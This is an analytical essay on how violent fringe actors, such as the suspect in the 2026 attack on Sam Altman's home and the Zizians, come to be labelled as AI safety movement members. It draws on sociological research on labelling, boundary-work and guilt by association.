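# Who Counts as AI Safety: How Fringe Actors Get a Movement's Label, and the Effect on AI Policy

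## Who is counted as part of AI safety

AI safety is a field of research into how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The term also refers to a loose movement of researchers, organisations, funders and activists who work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. The movement has no formal membership, so when someone on its fringe commits a violent act, other people have to decide whether that person belonged to it.

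The question of who counts as part of AI safety arose in April 2026, after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. A judge set a date for his preliminary hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Moreno-Gama had an account on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI wrote in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined the server about two years before the attack, had posted 34 messages, had not taken part in any campaign or attended any event, and "had no role in PauseAI". The group objected to commentators calling him a "PauseAI activist".

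But the day after the attack, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a long-standing critic of such groups, called him "an active PauseAI member", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A 20-year-old wrote ‘we are close to midnight’* (2026). Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026) that the man "held six community roles within PauseAI".

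Part of this quarrel may be over the word "role". On Discord, the chat platform that PauseAI uses, a role is a tag on a user's account that often gives access to particular channels. In 2024, PauseAI described its volunteer teams as each having a leader, a shared folder and a "Role" with a private channel on the server. Someone could have six of these tags without holding any position. Tan writes that PauseAI gave him the tags but offers no evidence of who assigned them, and many Discord servers let users pick their own. The dispute was over how much contact makes someone a member, since nobody disputed that he was on the server and wrote there.

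If he did what prosecutors allege, he fits the definition of a fringe actor, meaning a person or small group whose acts or views most people in a movement reject, but who shares some of its beliefs, places or history. The definition deliberately leaves open whether a fringe actor is a member of the movement.

### The circles and how they overlap

The oldest group is the rationalist community, which formed around the website LessWrong. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to a 1990s mailing list called the Extropians, whose members included a young Eliezer Yudkowsky. At the time, he wanted humanity to reach superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to make such a system benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. He now wants AI development shut down worldwide. Many people who later held senior posts in AI read or wrote for LessWrong,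 which grew out of his blog.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with money and careers, started in Oxford philosophy circles with a focus on global poverty. Its most influential foundation, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation's leaders at first doubted the case for AI safety, and one of them, Holden Karnofsky, published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Four years later they made AI risk an official area for grants. Justen, who discloses working at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, says the foundation has since spent more than $530 million on the cause.

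Grants of this kind built the movement's professional core, which includes technical researchers and policy institutes. The researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their designers intend, a problem the field calls alignment. The institutes brief legislators and draft rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade and created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this strategy the "inside game".

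Many of the insiders work for the companies whose products worry them. Seven senior OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough, and people in AI safety have argued about Anthropic ever since. Justen reports that some people close to Yudkowsky regard the company as hypocritical for building what its founders warn about. Some people closer to Coefficient Giving see it as the cautious competitor that can do safety research at the frontier and warn governments in time. Staff can also become public voices for the cause without anyone appointing them. In September 2026, an employee who had worked at Anthropic for four months warned that AI could end humanity, in a post that drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

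PauseAI works from outside the companies, through volunteers who petition, lobby and hold lawful protests. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose open letter that spring inspired the group's name. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, and Stop AI are separate organisations. Two former PauseAI activists set up Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to use civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman that she had kicked them out.

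In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI assign roles to their own group and others, using a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer. Moyer held that a durable movement needs citizens who share the concern, reformers inside institutions, change agents who organise the public, and rebels who force the issue through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes cast PauseAI as the change agent, and policy organisations such as ControlAI and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as the reformers. They class groups that build on general anti-AI feeling as rebels, and say they are wary of that scene's "occasionally violence-infused ethos". They admit that most readers would probably put PauseAI among the rebels, because it runs protests.

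AI ethics critics also want regulation, but because of harm that existing systems already do, such as facial recognition that works worse for some races. Their best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google until 2020. Many of these critics, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, dismiss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human, as science fiction or as a scam that distracts from immediate threats. However, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the division between ethics and alignment a "false binary" and treat the usual portraits of both camps as stereotypes.

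Local opponents of data centres, who often complain about water and energy use, are less closely connected to AI safety. The writer Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), connects their protests to "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power. The publication Transformer found little cohesion between communities fighting a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem would overwhelm any alliance between the two groups, and gave data-centre water use as an example of an issue on which they cannot agree.

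### Rival claims to the name

According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), "AI safety" once referred to practical problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and researchers later also adopted it for the study of AI systems that might seek power and harm people. Technical researchers, policy institutes, EA funders, most rationalists, PauseAI and safety teams inside AI companies now all apply the term to themselves. The ethics critics use a different name, and people fighting a local data centre have little reason to adopt this one.

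Guides for outsiders differ on who counts as part of AI safety. ITPro Today listed "AI safety" and "AI doomers" as two factions that share online forums, and placed Yudkowsky among the doomers, a mostly hostile name for people who think AI may destroy humanity. Justen's guide, which began as a talk for journalists new to the subject, traces AI safety back to Yudkowsky. A reporter deciding whether a devoted reader of Yudkowsky belongs to AI safety would get a different answer from each guide.

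For a while, people's vocabulary was a fair clue to which camp they belonged to. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) advised readers to listen for it, since one camp spoke of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and others of security or economics. Vocabulary soon became a much less reliable clue. By June 2024, when Axios published *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, "AI safety" had become a phrase like "election integrity", which everyone supports but each speaker defines in their own way. The movement had also broadened. After the release of ChatGPT, it gained the support of eminent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Justen finds that its agenda now ranges from engineered pandemics to job loss and child safety.

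Those last two worries also motivate the nationalist wing of Donald Trump's coalition. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* covers that wing's quarrel with the technology industry's libertarians. The wing's leading voices, including Steve Bannon, have no roots in LessWrong or EA. Da Rui and Fournes call the older core "existential AI safety", which suggests that "AI safety" alone no longer identifies it.

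### Why nobody can settle who is a member

PauseAI alone has an international body, national groups that typically have their own legal entities, volunteer teams and local communities. According to PauseAI's *Organization*, most of the groups talk on the same Discord server. Anyone can join it. Elmore relied on these distinctions when reporters called her about the attack. She told Goldman that the suspect had written on the global server, which is separate from her group's organising channels, and that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". He had also joined Stop AI's public forum. Depending on who is speaking, "member" can mean someone who reads such a forum, posts on it, collects tags, volunteers or holds a position.

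Tan cites funding as well as membership, and counts more than $1 billion behind advocacy about AI and extinction. The groups do share donors, but that is a poor guide to which of them belong together. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, according to ITPro Today, and its main donor, Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic. His fortune has therefore supported both an institute whose co-founder wants AI development shut down and a company that builds some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. Little of the money reached the protesters. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, about a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving has spent on AI risk. They were appealing for donations at the time and had reason to stress how little they spent, but even a figure several times larger would be a small fraction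 of the $1 billion Tan counts.

Who counts as "fringe" also depends on who is judging. Elmore considered the founders of Stop AI too extreme to keep. The policy writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, fears that a popular campaign "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters", and some insiders would count PauseAI among those protesters. PauseAI replies that concern about advanced AI "is not a fringe position", and cites members of Congress and leading researchers who share it.

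### Legitimacy and the people who apply labels

These disputes matter because a label can change a group's legitimacy, meaning whether the public and officials believe it deserves to be heard on policy. Legitimacy is different from agreement. A voter may think AI is dangerous but regard those protesting about it as cranks, while a minister who rejects a pause may still think its advocates deserve a meeting.

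The public is the largest and least attentive audience. Possible allies pay closer attention because they have to decide whether to appear beside a group. Justen recounts that in July 2025 Bannon and several Republican politicians opposed a measure to punish states for regulating AI, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and that it failed by 99 votes to 1. Partners who agree on one bill and little else can easily leave if the association becomes embarrassing.

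Officials, the third audience, watch the other two. da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that political leaders take notice of a movement when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A firebombing damages a movement's display of worthiness if the attacker comes to be labeled as part of it. Expelling or denouncing people to protect that worthiness can reduce the movement's unity and numbers.

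A labeller is anyone who publicly says that a person does or does not belong to a movement. Journalists label people because readers need to know quickly who somebody is. Three days after the attack, a headline in Fortune (2026) called the accused a 20-year-old "AI doomer", which describes a belief without indicating his affiliation.

Opponents want the movement held responsible for the act. *The Campaign to Kill American AI Runs Through San Francisco* (2026), published on Tan's website Garry's List, describes PauseAI and the data-centre protests as a single "anti-AI movement" backed by foreign money. This partisan account leaves out how little those groups have in common. Weiss-Blatt made a more careful case, telling Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who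 studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. Their disagreement is about the movement's influence, and it would remain even if everyone accepted that the suspect was never a member.

Insiders want to distance themselves from an attack quickly. The chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, condemned the attack the day it happened (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026). Insiders also know the most about who did what and have the strongest motive to play it down. An investigator with access to the server's records could at least check PauseAI's count of 34 messages.

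Officials need a label for narrower purposes. A prosecutor has to prove what a defendant did and intended, which often doesn't require deciding which movement he belonged to. Police and intelligence agencies have to judge whether others might follow his example, so they care more about his associates. A legislator has to choose whom to meet, and may have only a headline to go on.

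## Theory: how labels attach and what one person's act can show

Sociologists have long studied how labels come to stick to people, and the quarrel over whether the Altman suspect belonged to PauseAI is an example. In *Outsiders*, a 1963 book on deviance, Becker argued that a person who breaks a rule becomes a deviant only if other people respond by applying the rule to him. "The deviant is one to whom that label has successfully been applied," he wrote. He argued that whether people apply the rule depends on who the person is, who feels harmed and when it happens.

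Becker took an example from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's work in the Trobriand Islands. A youth had an affair with his maternal cousin, which broke the islanders' rule against relationships within a clan. People knew and disapproved but did nothing. The youth's conduct had not changed when the girl's former lover accused him of incest in front of the whole community, and he killed himself the next morning.

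Becker's account applies fairly well to membership of a movement, even though most members are happy to have that label. On his theory, a loose connection between a violent person and a movement will often go unmentioned until somebody with a motive and an audience points it out. Timing should matter too. Becker noted that police pursue gambling or drug use in "drives", when the same behaviour becomes more dangerous for the people doing it, and a movement already under attack is in a similar position. Power should also matter, because an investor with a large following has a better chance of attaching a label to a group of volunteers than the volunteers have of removing it.

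None of this makes labels arbitrary. Becker suggested keeping "rule-breaking" as a separate term for the conduct itself, and he thought labellers made two kinds of mistake. The Open University's *Howard Becker and the turn to control* calls a person who did the act but escaped the label a false negative, and a person who has the label but did nothing a false positive. An investigator can at least try to find out who committed a crime, but people have to agree on what counts as membership of AI safety before they can check whether someone is a member.

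### Why insiders draw the line where they do

Philosophers spent decades looking for the property that separates science from everything else. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked what scientists gain by drawing the line. He used the term "boundary-work" to describe how scientists publicly credit science with selected characteristics to set it apart from something else. Boundary policing in AI safety closely resembles this practice.

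Gieryn's main example was John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who wanted more public money for research. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he argued against engineers, who had built steam engines without much help from scientists. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was being dishonest, because both descriptions of science are accurate.

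Tyndall used boundary-work to expand into a rival's territory. Anatomists in early 19th-century Edinburgh used it to expel the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. The phrenologists' leader, George Combe, failed to get a university chair and could not form a phrenology section in the national scientific association, though some phrenological ideas later entered respectable psychology.

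Scientists also used the line to avoid blame. In 1982, Reagan administration officials worried that open American research was helping the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered that university research was "basic" and had contributed very little to the problem. The panel blamed equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. In the same report, it argued that basic research deserved support because military and civilian technology depended on it.

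If Gieryn is right, a movement's insiders will draw its boundary widely when counting supporters and narrowly when someone is blaming them. PauseAI cites sympathetic members of Congress, who hold no role in the group, but disowns the accused, saying he held no role. Both positions can be right, because people can share a group's concern without belonging to it. Opponents have the opposite incentive, and Tan's funding total includes as many organisations as possible.

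Self-interest is probably only part of why insiders disown an attacker so quickly. People also judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider, which psychologists call the "black sheep effect". *Protecting the Ingroup* (Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2001) describes the original 1988 experiments, in which Belgian participants rated an unlikable Belgian lower than an unlikable North African, and a likable Belgian higher than a likable North African. A follow-up found the effect only for traits that helped to define the group. People in AI safety who see careful reasoning and nonviolence as central to their identity should therefore react especially strongly to a firebomber.

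In their own experiment, Coull and colleagues had 63 psychology students read about four psychologists, one of whom was cold, interrupted his patients and mixed up their records. The students read while a recording about Andorra played, and later took a quiz on the recording. Those who identified strongly with psychologists judged the bad one more harshly, and their quiz results suggested that he had taken up more of their attention. The researchers think that committed members want to conclude that such a person is not a true member but feel they need grounds, so they look for some. The quiz results fit that explanation but cannot show what the students were thinking about.

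Later findings are more mixed. Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026), in *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, asked New Zealanders to judge compatriots who broke pandemic rules. Belief in the rules made a modest difference to how harshly people judged, but attachment to the national group made none after the researchers controlled for other factors. The study included no foreign rule-breakers, so it can help explain why people condemn members of their own group but cannot show whether they judge them more harshly than outsiders. Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015), in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, had 52 students play a competitive game in groups. The students rated unfair players from their own group more harshly than unfair outsiders, but did not retaliate against them more. Harsh criticism from insiders may therefore be a poor predictor of whether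 they will ban anyone or change their rules. It is also weak evidence of whether an attacker was a member, because insiders have reason to condemn him whether they think he belonged or want to show that he did not.

### What the public does with the label

A scandal can make people think worse or better of those around the culprit. The effect is called assimilation when people come to see the others as like him, and contrast when the others look better by comparison. In *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, Bless and Schwarz (1991) found both effects with the same scandal. They asked some of their 32 German students to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal a little like Watergate. All the students then rated how trustworthy politicians were on a scale from 1 to 11. Among those who rated politicians in general first, thinking about the scandal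 lowered the average from 5.0 to 3.4. Among those who first rated three particular politicians with no part in the affair, it raised the average from 4.9 to 5.6.

The explanation is that the broad category "politicians in general" includes the guilty politicians, who lower its average, while a different individual politician is judged against them and looks better by comparison. By the same logic, an attack could lower trust in "the AI safety movement" while raising trust in a named research institute. But the study had only eight students in each group, and the rise in trust for individual politicians fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students also had no party preference. Bless and Schwarz warned that someone already hostile to a particular politician might group him with the guilty ones, and someone who dislikes the institute could likewise group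 it with the attacker.

Bless, Igou and colleagues found the same pattern in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, and both effects shrank when people had other relevant politicians in mind. This is bad for a little-known movement, because a voter who cannot name anyone else in AI safety can judge it only by the attacker.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) applies the same two ideas to protest. It treats a positive radical flank effect as contrast and a negative one as assimilation, which it also calls "guilt by association". Its experiments found contrast.

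A change in trust may affect some kinds of legitimacy more than others. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on whether it finds an organisation easy to understand and takes it for granted. A violent act most obviously threatens moral legitimacy. A legislator who needs technical advice on an AI bill may keep taking a group's calls for pragmatic reasons, though perhaps while avoiding public association with it. AI safety is weakest in cognitive legitimacy, because few people have a settled idea of what an AI safety organisation is, and a notorious attacker can give them one.

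Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) add in *Organizational Legitimacy* that people hardly ever examine the legitimacy of most organisations, accepting them passively until some shock makes them look again. Once an organisation's legitimacy is in open dispute, it has less freedom, outsiders watch it more closely and some partners stay away. An attack could bring the legitimacy of an uninvolved group into dispute, and the group might be harmed even if the inquiry cleared it.

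### Six tests of belonging

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether an attacker belonged to a movement, and each can mislead.

| Test | What to ask | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Did he call himself a member? | Anyone can claim a movement, and he may disown it to protect it |
| Formal role | Did a group give him a post or duties? | Most supporters of a loose movement have neither |
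| Material support | Did the movement give him money, housing or equipment? | The giver may have known nothing of his plans |
| Motive | Did he act for reasons drawn from its ideas? | People pick up ideas from groups they have never dealt with |
| Endorsement | Did its leaders encourage or approve the act? | Leaders have every reason to deny it afterwards |
| Personal history | Had he worked, lived or studied in its institutions? | People leave movements, and some come to hate them |

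In one hypothetical case, a researcher who quarrelled with her AI safety institute and left three years ago now calls herself an anarchist. An EA foundation once gave her a grant. She burns down an empty data centre and leaves a letter quoting the institute's papers on human extinction. The institute's director denounces her the same day. Material support, motive and personal history connect her to AI safety, but self-description, formal role and endorsement do not. In a second case, a man who calls himself an AI safety activist online, but has never met another one, attacks a manager at an AI company over an unpaid invoice. Only self-description connects him to AI safety.

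Adding up the results would not help, because the tests answer different questions. Formal role, material support and endorsement concern what the movement did, so they matter most for blame. Motive and personal history concern what influenced the attacker, so they matter most to anyone trying to prevent another attack. Self-description shows how the attacker saw himself, which may affect who copies him. In the Altman case, the dispute over Discord tags is about formal role. The suspect's messages on the server would be a limited personal history, whatever the tags meant. Reporting that he "posted on PauseAI's public server" is more useful to readers than calling him a "member", because they can weigh that fact without having to guess which test the reporter applied.

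### Guilt by association and "no true Scotsman"

Critics of a movement tend to assign guilt by association, which means blaming people for an act because they share a belief, a place or an acquaintance with the person who did it. Defenders are right to object when critics have no other grounds for blame. But defenders tend to make the opposite error and object even when the association consisted of doing something blameworthy, such as funding a man who had already talked about violence, or hearing a specific threat and telling nobody.

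The "no true Scotsman" defence gets its name from an example by the philosopher Antony Flew. Someone insists that no Scotsman would do a certain thing, learns of one who did, and answers that no *true* Scotsman would. He has protected his claim by changing the definition. Insiders do this when they invent a condition of membership after an attack and apply it only to the attacker. One way to check is to ask whether the group would have counted the attacker as a supporter the day before the attack.

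Accusing a group of this is unfair if the group had already published its rule and enforced it against people who had caused no scandal. Elmore's account of removing the future founders of Stop AI supports such a defence for PauseAI US. A group that bars violence in its written rules but has never enforced them has a weaker defence, though still a better one than a group that has only just written the rule.

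The two charges are often made in the same argument. A critic calls the attacker a member of the movement because of his motive, while an insider says he was not a member because he had no role in it. Each accuses the other of a fallacy, though both may have their facts right.

### What one attack says about the rate of violence

People who agree that an attacker belonged to a movement may still disagree about what his act shows about the other members. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members for three years, or 30,000 member-years, and one of them commits an attack. The simplest estimate of the movement's rate of violence is 3.3 attacks per 100,000 member-years, but with the same underlying rate there could easily have been no attacks, or several, by chance.

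The Poisson distribution describes how many events to expect when they occur independently at a steady average rate. If $\lambda$ is the average number of attacks for a group of this size over this period, a 95% interval contains the values of $\lambda$ that fit reasonably well with seeing exactly one. At the lower end, the chance of seeing one or more attacks is only 2.5%:

$$1 - e^{-\lambda} = 0.025, \quad \text{so } \lambda \approx 0.03$$

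At the upper end, the chance of seeing one or none is only 2.5%:

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.025, \quad \text{so } \lambda \approx 5.6$$

The true rate could therefore be from about 0.08 to 19 attacks per 100,000 member-years, a 220-fold range. Even with no attacks, the upper limit would have been about 12. One case is too little evidence to tell whether the movement is more or less violent than the general population. Ten attacks would narrow the interval to 4.8 to 18.4 expected events, less than a fourfold range.

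Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because it takes the number of members as known. Every rate is ten times higher if only 1,000 people count as members, and ten times lower if 100,000 do. The test of membership also has to be the same for the attacker as for everyone else, so a critic who counts him because he posted on a public server must count all the other people who posted there. Someone who picks a movement to study because it has just had an attack will tend to overestimate its rate. And if one attack inspires another, the events are not independent and the uncertainty is greater still.

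A single case can show that something is possible. If a man's dated writings show that he took up an idea, then formed a plan because of it and used it to choose his target, investigators can trace the act back to the idea. That refutes the claim that nobody could read the movement's warnings as a reason for violence. It cannot show how many readers will act as he did. Investigators would also need to consider whether he had been looking for a reason to hurt someone and would have found one elsewhere. The details of the case may reveal a problem that others can fix, such as a moderator who saw a threat but had no one to report it to.

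### Responsibility for what ideas inspire

If investigators do establish such a route, the best argument that the movement bears some responsibility rests on what it tells people. Some of its best-known figures say that a few identifiable companies may soon kill everyone. Most people believe that force is sometimes justified to prevent a killing, so a listener can easily conclude that it is justified here. Anyone who repeats the warning to millions can foresee that a few of them will draw that conclusion. The speakers also choose their words, and they gain attention and donations from the urgency.

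People in AI safety take credit when someone reads their work and becomes a researcher or drafts a law. If their ideas get credit for the researcher, it is hard to see why those ideas should get none of the blame for the firebomber. Gieryn's National Academy panel shows why this point about consistency is uncomfortable.

A warning can be both dangerous and worth giving. If the risk is real, silence could lead to far more deaths than an occasional attack would, and a rule against saying anything that might inspire violence would stop campaigners from speaking on any subject where lives are at stake. The attacker also adds his own premise that violence would work. Burning one executive's gate does nothing to stop his company or its competitors, and it makes lawful regulation harder to win. The movement asked its readers to do research and not to hurt anyone, so it can fairly take credit for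 the research and reject blame for the violence.

That reply answers the claim that the movement shares the attacker's guilt, but it leaves the movement with a smaller responsibility. Leaders can use the reply only if they clearly rejected violence before any attack, which rules out those who joked about bombing data centres. Leaders also remain answerable for whether they stated the danger with more confidence than they had, and for what they did when someone in their own chat room began to talk about killing people.

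## Case reports: the Zizians, Stop AI and the attack on Sam Altman's home

People who argue about whether AI safety leads to violence usually have three cases in mind. Authorities link the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the rationalist community, to six deaths, but nobody accuses them of attacking an AI company. Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, and his colleagues came to fear he would attack AI developers. The suspect in the third case allegedly did attack an AI executive, Sam Altman, but had only a slight connection to any organisation.

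### The Zizians

Jack LaSota, who writes as Ziz, came to the rationalist community in a common way. She followed LessWrong's debates on ethics and AI, admired Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. There she attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking and has had close ties to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Some people who met her then remember her as quiet and say she wore dark robes to parties where other guests wore cat ears.

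By 2019 LaSota had turned against both institutions. That November she and three others, in masks and robes, blocked the way into a retreat centre in Sonoma County where CFAR alumni were meeting. They accused CFAR and MIRI of covering up sexual misconduct and mistreating transgender women. Sheriff's deputies arrested all four.

The deaths began three years later, in November 2022. According to prosecutors in Vallejo, California, tenants with ties to LaSota attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword and knives. Lind survived and shot one of them dead. That New Year's Eve, somebody shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member of the group, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 an attacker killed Lind, the main witness against his former tenants. Three days later, a traffic stop in Vermont turned into a shootout that killed David Maland, a US Border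 Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a German member of the group.

Two of the six dead were members of the group. News reports, including *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026), usually describe the group as "linked to six deaths", which a hurried reader could take to mean six murder victims.

Most of what prosecutors say about these deaths remains an allegation. In June 2026 a Pennsylvania district attorney, Tanner Rouse, charged the Zajkos' daughter Michelle with their murder, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). A neighbour's doorbell camera had recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!" Rita Zajko had texted her daughter a few hours earlier to try to end their estrangement. Rouse is certain that Michelle Zajko was in the house and arranged the deaths,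 but he does not claim to know who fired and cannot name her accomplices, according to Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*. She denies any part in the deaths, and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

She also faces a charge of supplying the gun that killed Maland. Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car that Maland stopped, has pleaded not guilty to murdering him and could face the death penalty. In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyer questioned whether police had described the shooting accurately, as Keays reported in *‘Substantial concerns’* (2026). Keays reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) that a hearing in late September was the first in the case in more than a year, and that the judge, who thought the government was taking too long to share its evidence, scheduled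 another for 23 November.

In California, prosecutors charged two of Lind's tenants over the sword attack and later charged a man named Maximilian Snyder with Lind's murder.

Authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader, but none of the charges ABC News lists against her is for a killing. Pennsylvania police charged her in January 2023 with obstructing the Zajko investigation, after finding her at the same hotel as Michelle Zajko. In February 2025, police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank after a Maryland landowner complained about people living in box trucks on his property. All three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. Federal prosecutors have also charged LaSota with possessing a gun while a fugitive. In that case, a judge approved her lawyers' request for a mental competence evaluation, and Fenton reported in November 2026 that LaSota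 would represent herself.

Reporters have found it hard to say what sort of group this is. The Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, described young computer scientists who seem to share "radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence". Given that list, an editor could as easily have presented the killings as a story about animal rights as one about AI. "Cultlike" has become the usual adjective, and police in Maryland wrote of the "Zizians Cult". LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

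Rationalists acknowledged a connection. The opening post of a LessWrong discussion, *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, attributed the killings to people who had allegedly "participated in aspiring rationalist spaces". One user described the group's ideology as a mixture of rationalism, anarchism and LaSota's own ideas. According to this user, the rationalist elements were the historical importance of AI, a warped theory of decision-making and the hope of training one's mind to do much more. The anarchist elements were the beliefs that the state is an oppressor and that strategic violence can be right. LaSota's main addition was the idea that the two halves of each person's brain contain two separate people.

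Before police arrested Snyder, another user had said in an interview that linking all the deaths seemed a stretch. In the thread, this user conceded that denying a connection would now be "kinda dumb". Someone who had known Bauckholt as a "nonviolent nerd" asked how to notice if a friend, or they themselves, were starting down the same road. These users were trying to understand the danger, and some were plainly not thinking about public relations.

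Of the three cases, the label "AI" fits the Zizians worst. The four outsiders who died were a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent. Calling the Zizians an AI safety group partly reflects LaSota's background, but it would not have helped anyone predict whom the group might hurt.

### Whether the community rejected the group or helped to produce it

Insiders often respond to the "rationalist" label by saying the community rejected LaSota and her friends years before the killings in 2025. The dates support this claim. The 2019 protest targeted the community's own institutions, and the LessWrong thread links to a Medium article about the group from February 2023, nearly two years before the Vermont shootout.

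But the break came after LaSota had taken up rationalist ideas and found companions among rationalists. The most searching account of what LaSota might have found there is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article in the magazine *Asterisk* by Brennan, another rationalist insider. Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to the Zizians or to other troubled groups around the community. They included former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These relationships probably made the answers franker, but they also give a writer reasons to be kind.

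By Brennan's count, the community has had perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, two of which came to believe they were dealing with demons. Several interviewees blamed the Sequences, the Yudkowsky essays that first drew rationalists together, for supplying "the raw material for a cult". The essays promise a learnable art of thinking that will solve readers' problems and admit them to a small elite who shape humanity's future. Brennan thinks this promise is false and appeals most to people in serious trouble, who then look for someone who can keep it. Yudkowsky has shown little interest in being that person. He keeps his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

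Academics who study abusive groups often treat doctrine as secondary and blame isolation, sleep deprivation or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their groups the beliefs came first. For the Zizians, Brennan points to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Some rationalists have worked on how to choose when other people can predict your choices. If a blackmailer can foresee that you will never pay, he gains nothing by threatening you. A policy of never paying can therefore be worthwhile, even if paying would sometimes do you less harm.

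According to Brennan, the Zizians turned this into a rule that one should always escalate when threatened. The rule omits the condition that made the original argument work. A border agent who stops a car knows nothing about the passengers' theory of threats, so their willingness to shoot cannot deter him and can only get people killed once he is there.

Snyder is Brennan's best evidence that ideas alone could lead someone to kill. Before his arrest he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had few chances to coerce him. If he killed Lind, he did it without living under a leader's control. But a court would have to establish that he did it, and revenge could also explain the killing, since Lind had shot one member of the group and was going to testify against others. Mental illness is another possible explanation. Brennan calls any account of the Zizians'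 inner workings speculative, because the group has no former members to interview.

The same beliefs affected other people very differently. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He believed that the whole future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He learned, found work as a programmer and now donates to AI safety and global health. At Leverage Research, some teams came to fear one another's demons, while others stayed fairly normal. The normal teams tended to have a task in the outside world, such as launching a cryptocurrency. The ones that went wrong spent up to ten hours at a time examining each other's minds. So the beliefs alone were not enough to make a group go wrong, and Brennan, in comparing the cases, gives a good deal of weight to isolation and inward-looking talk.

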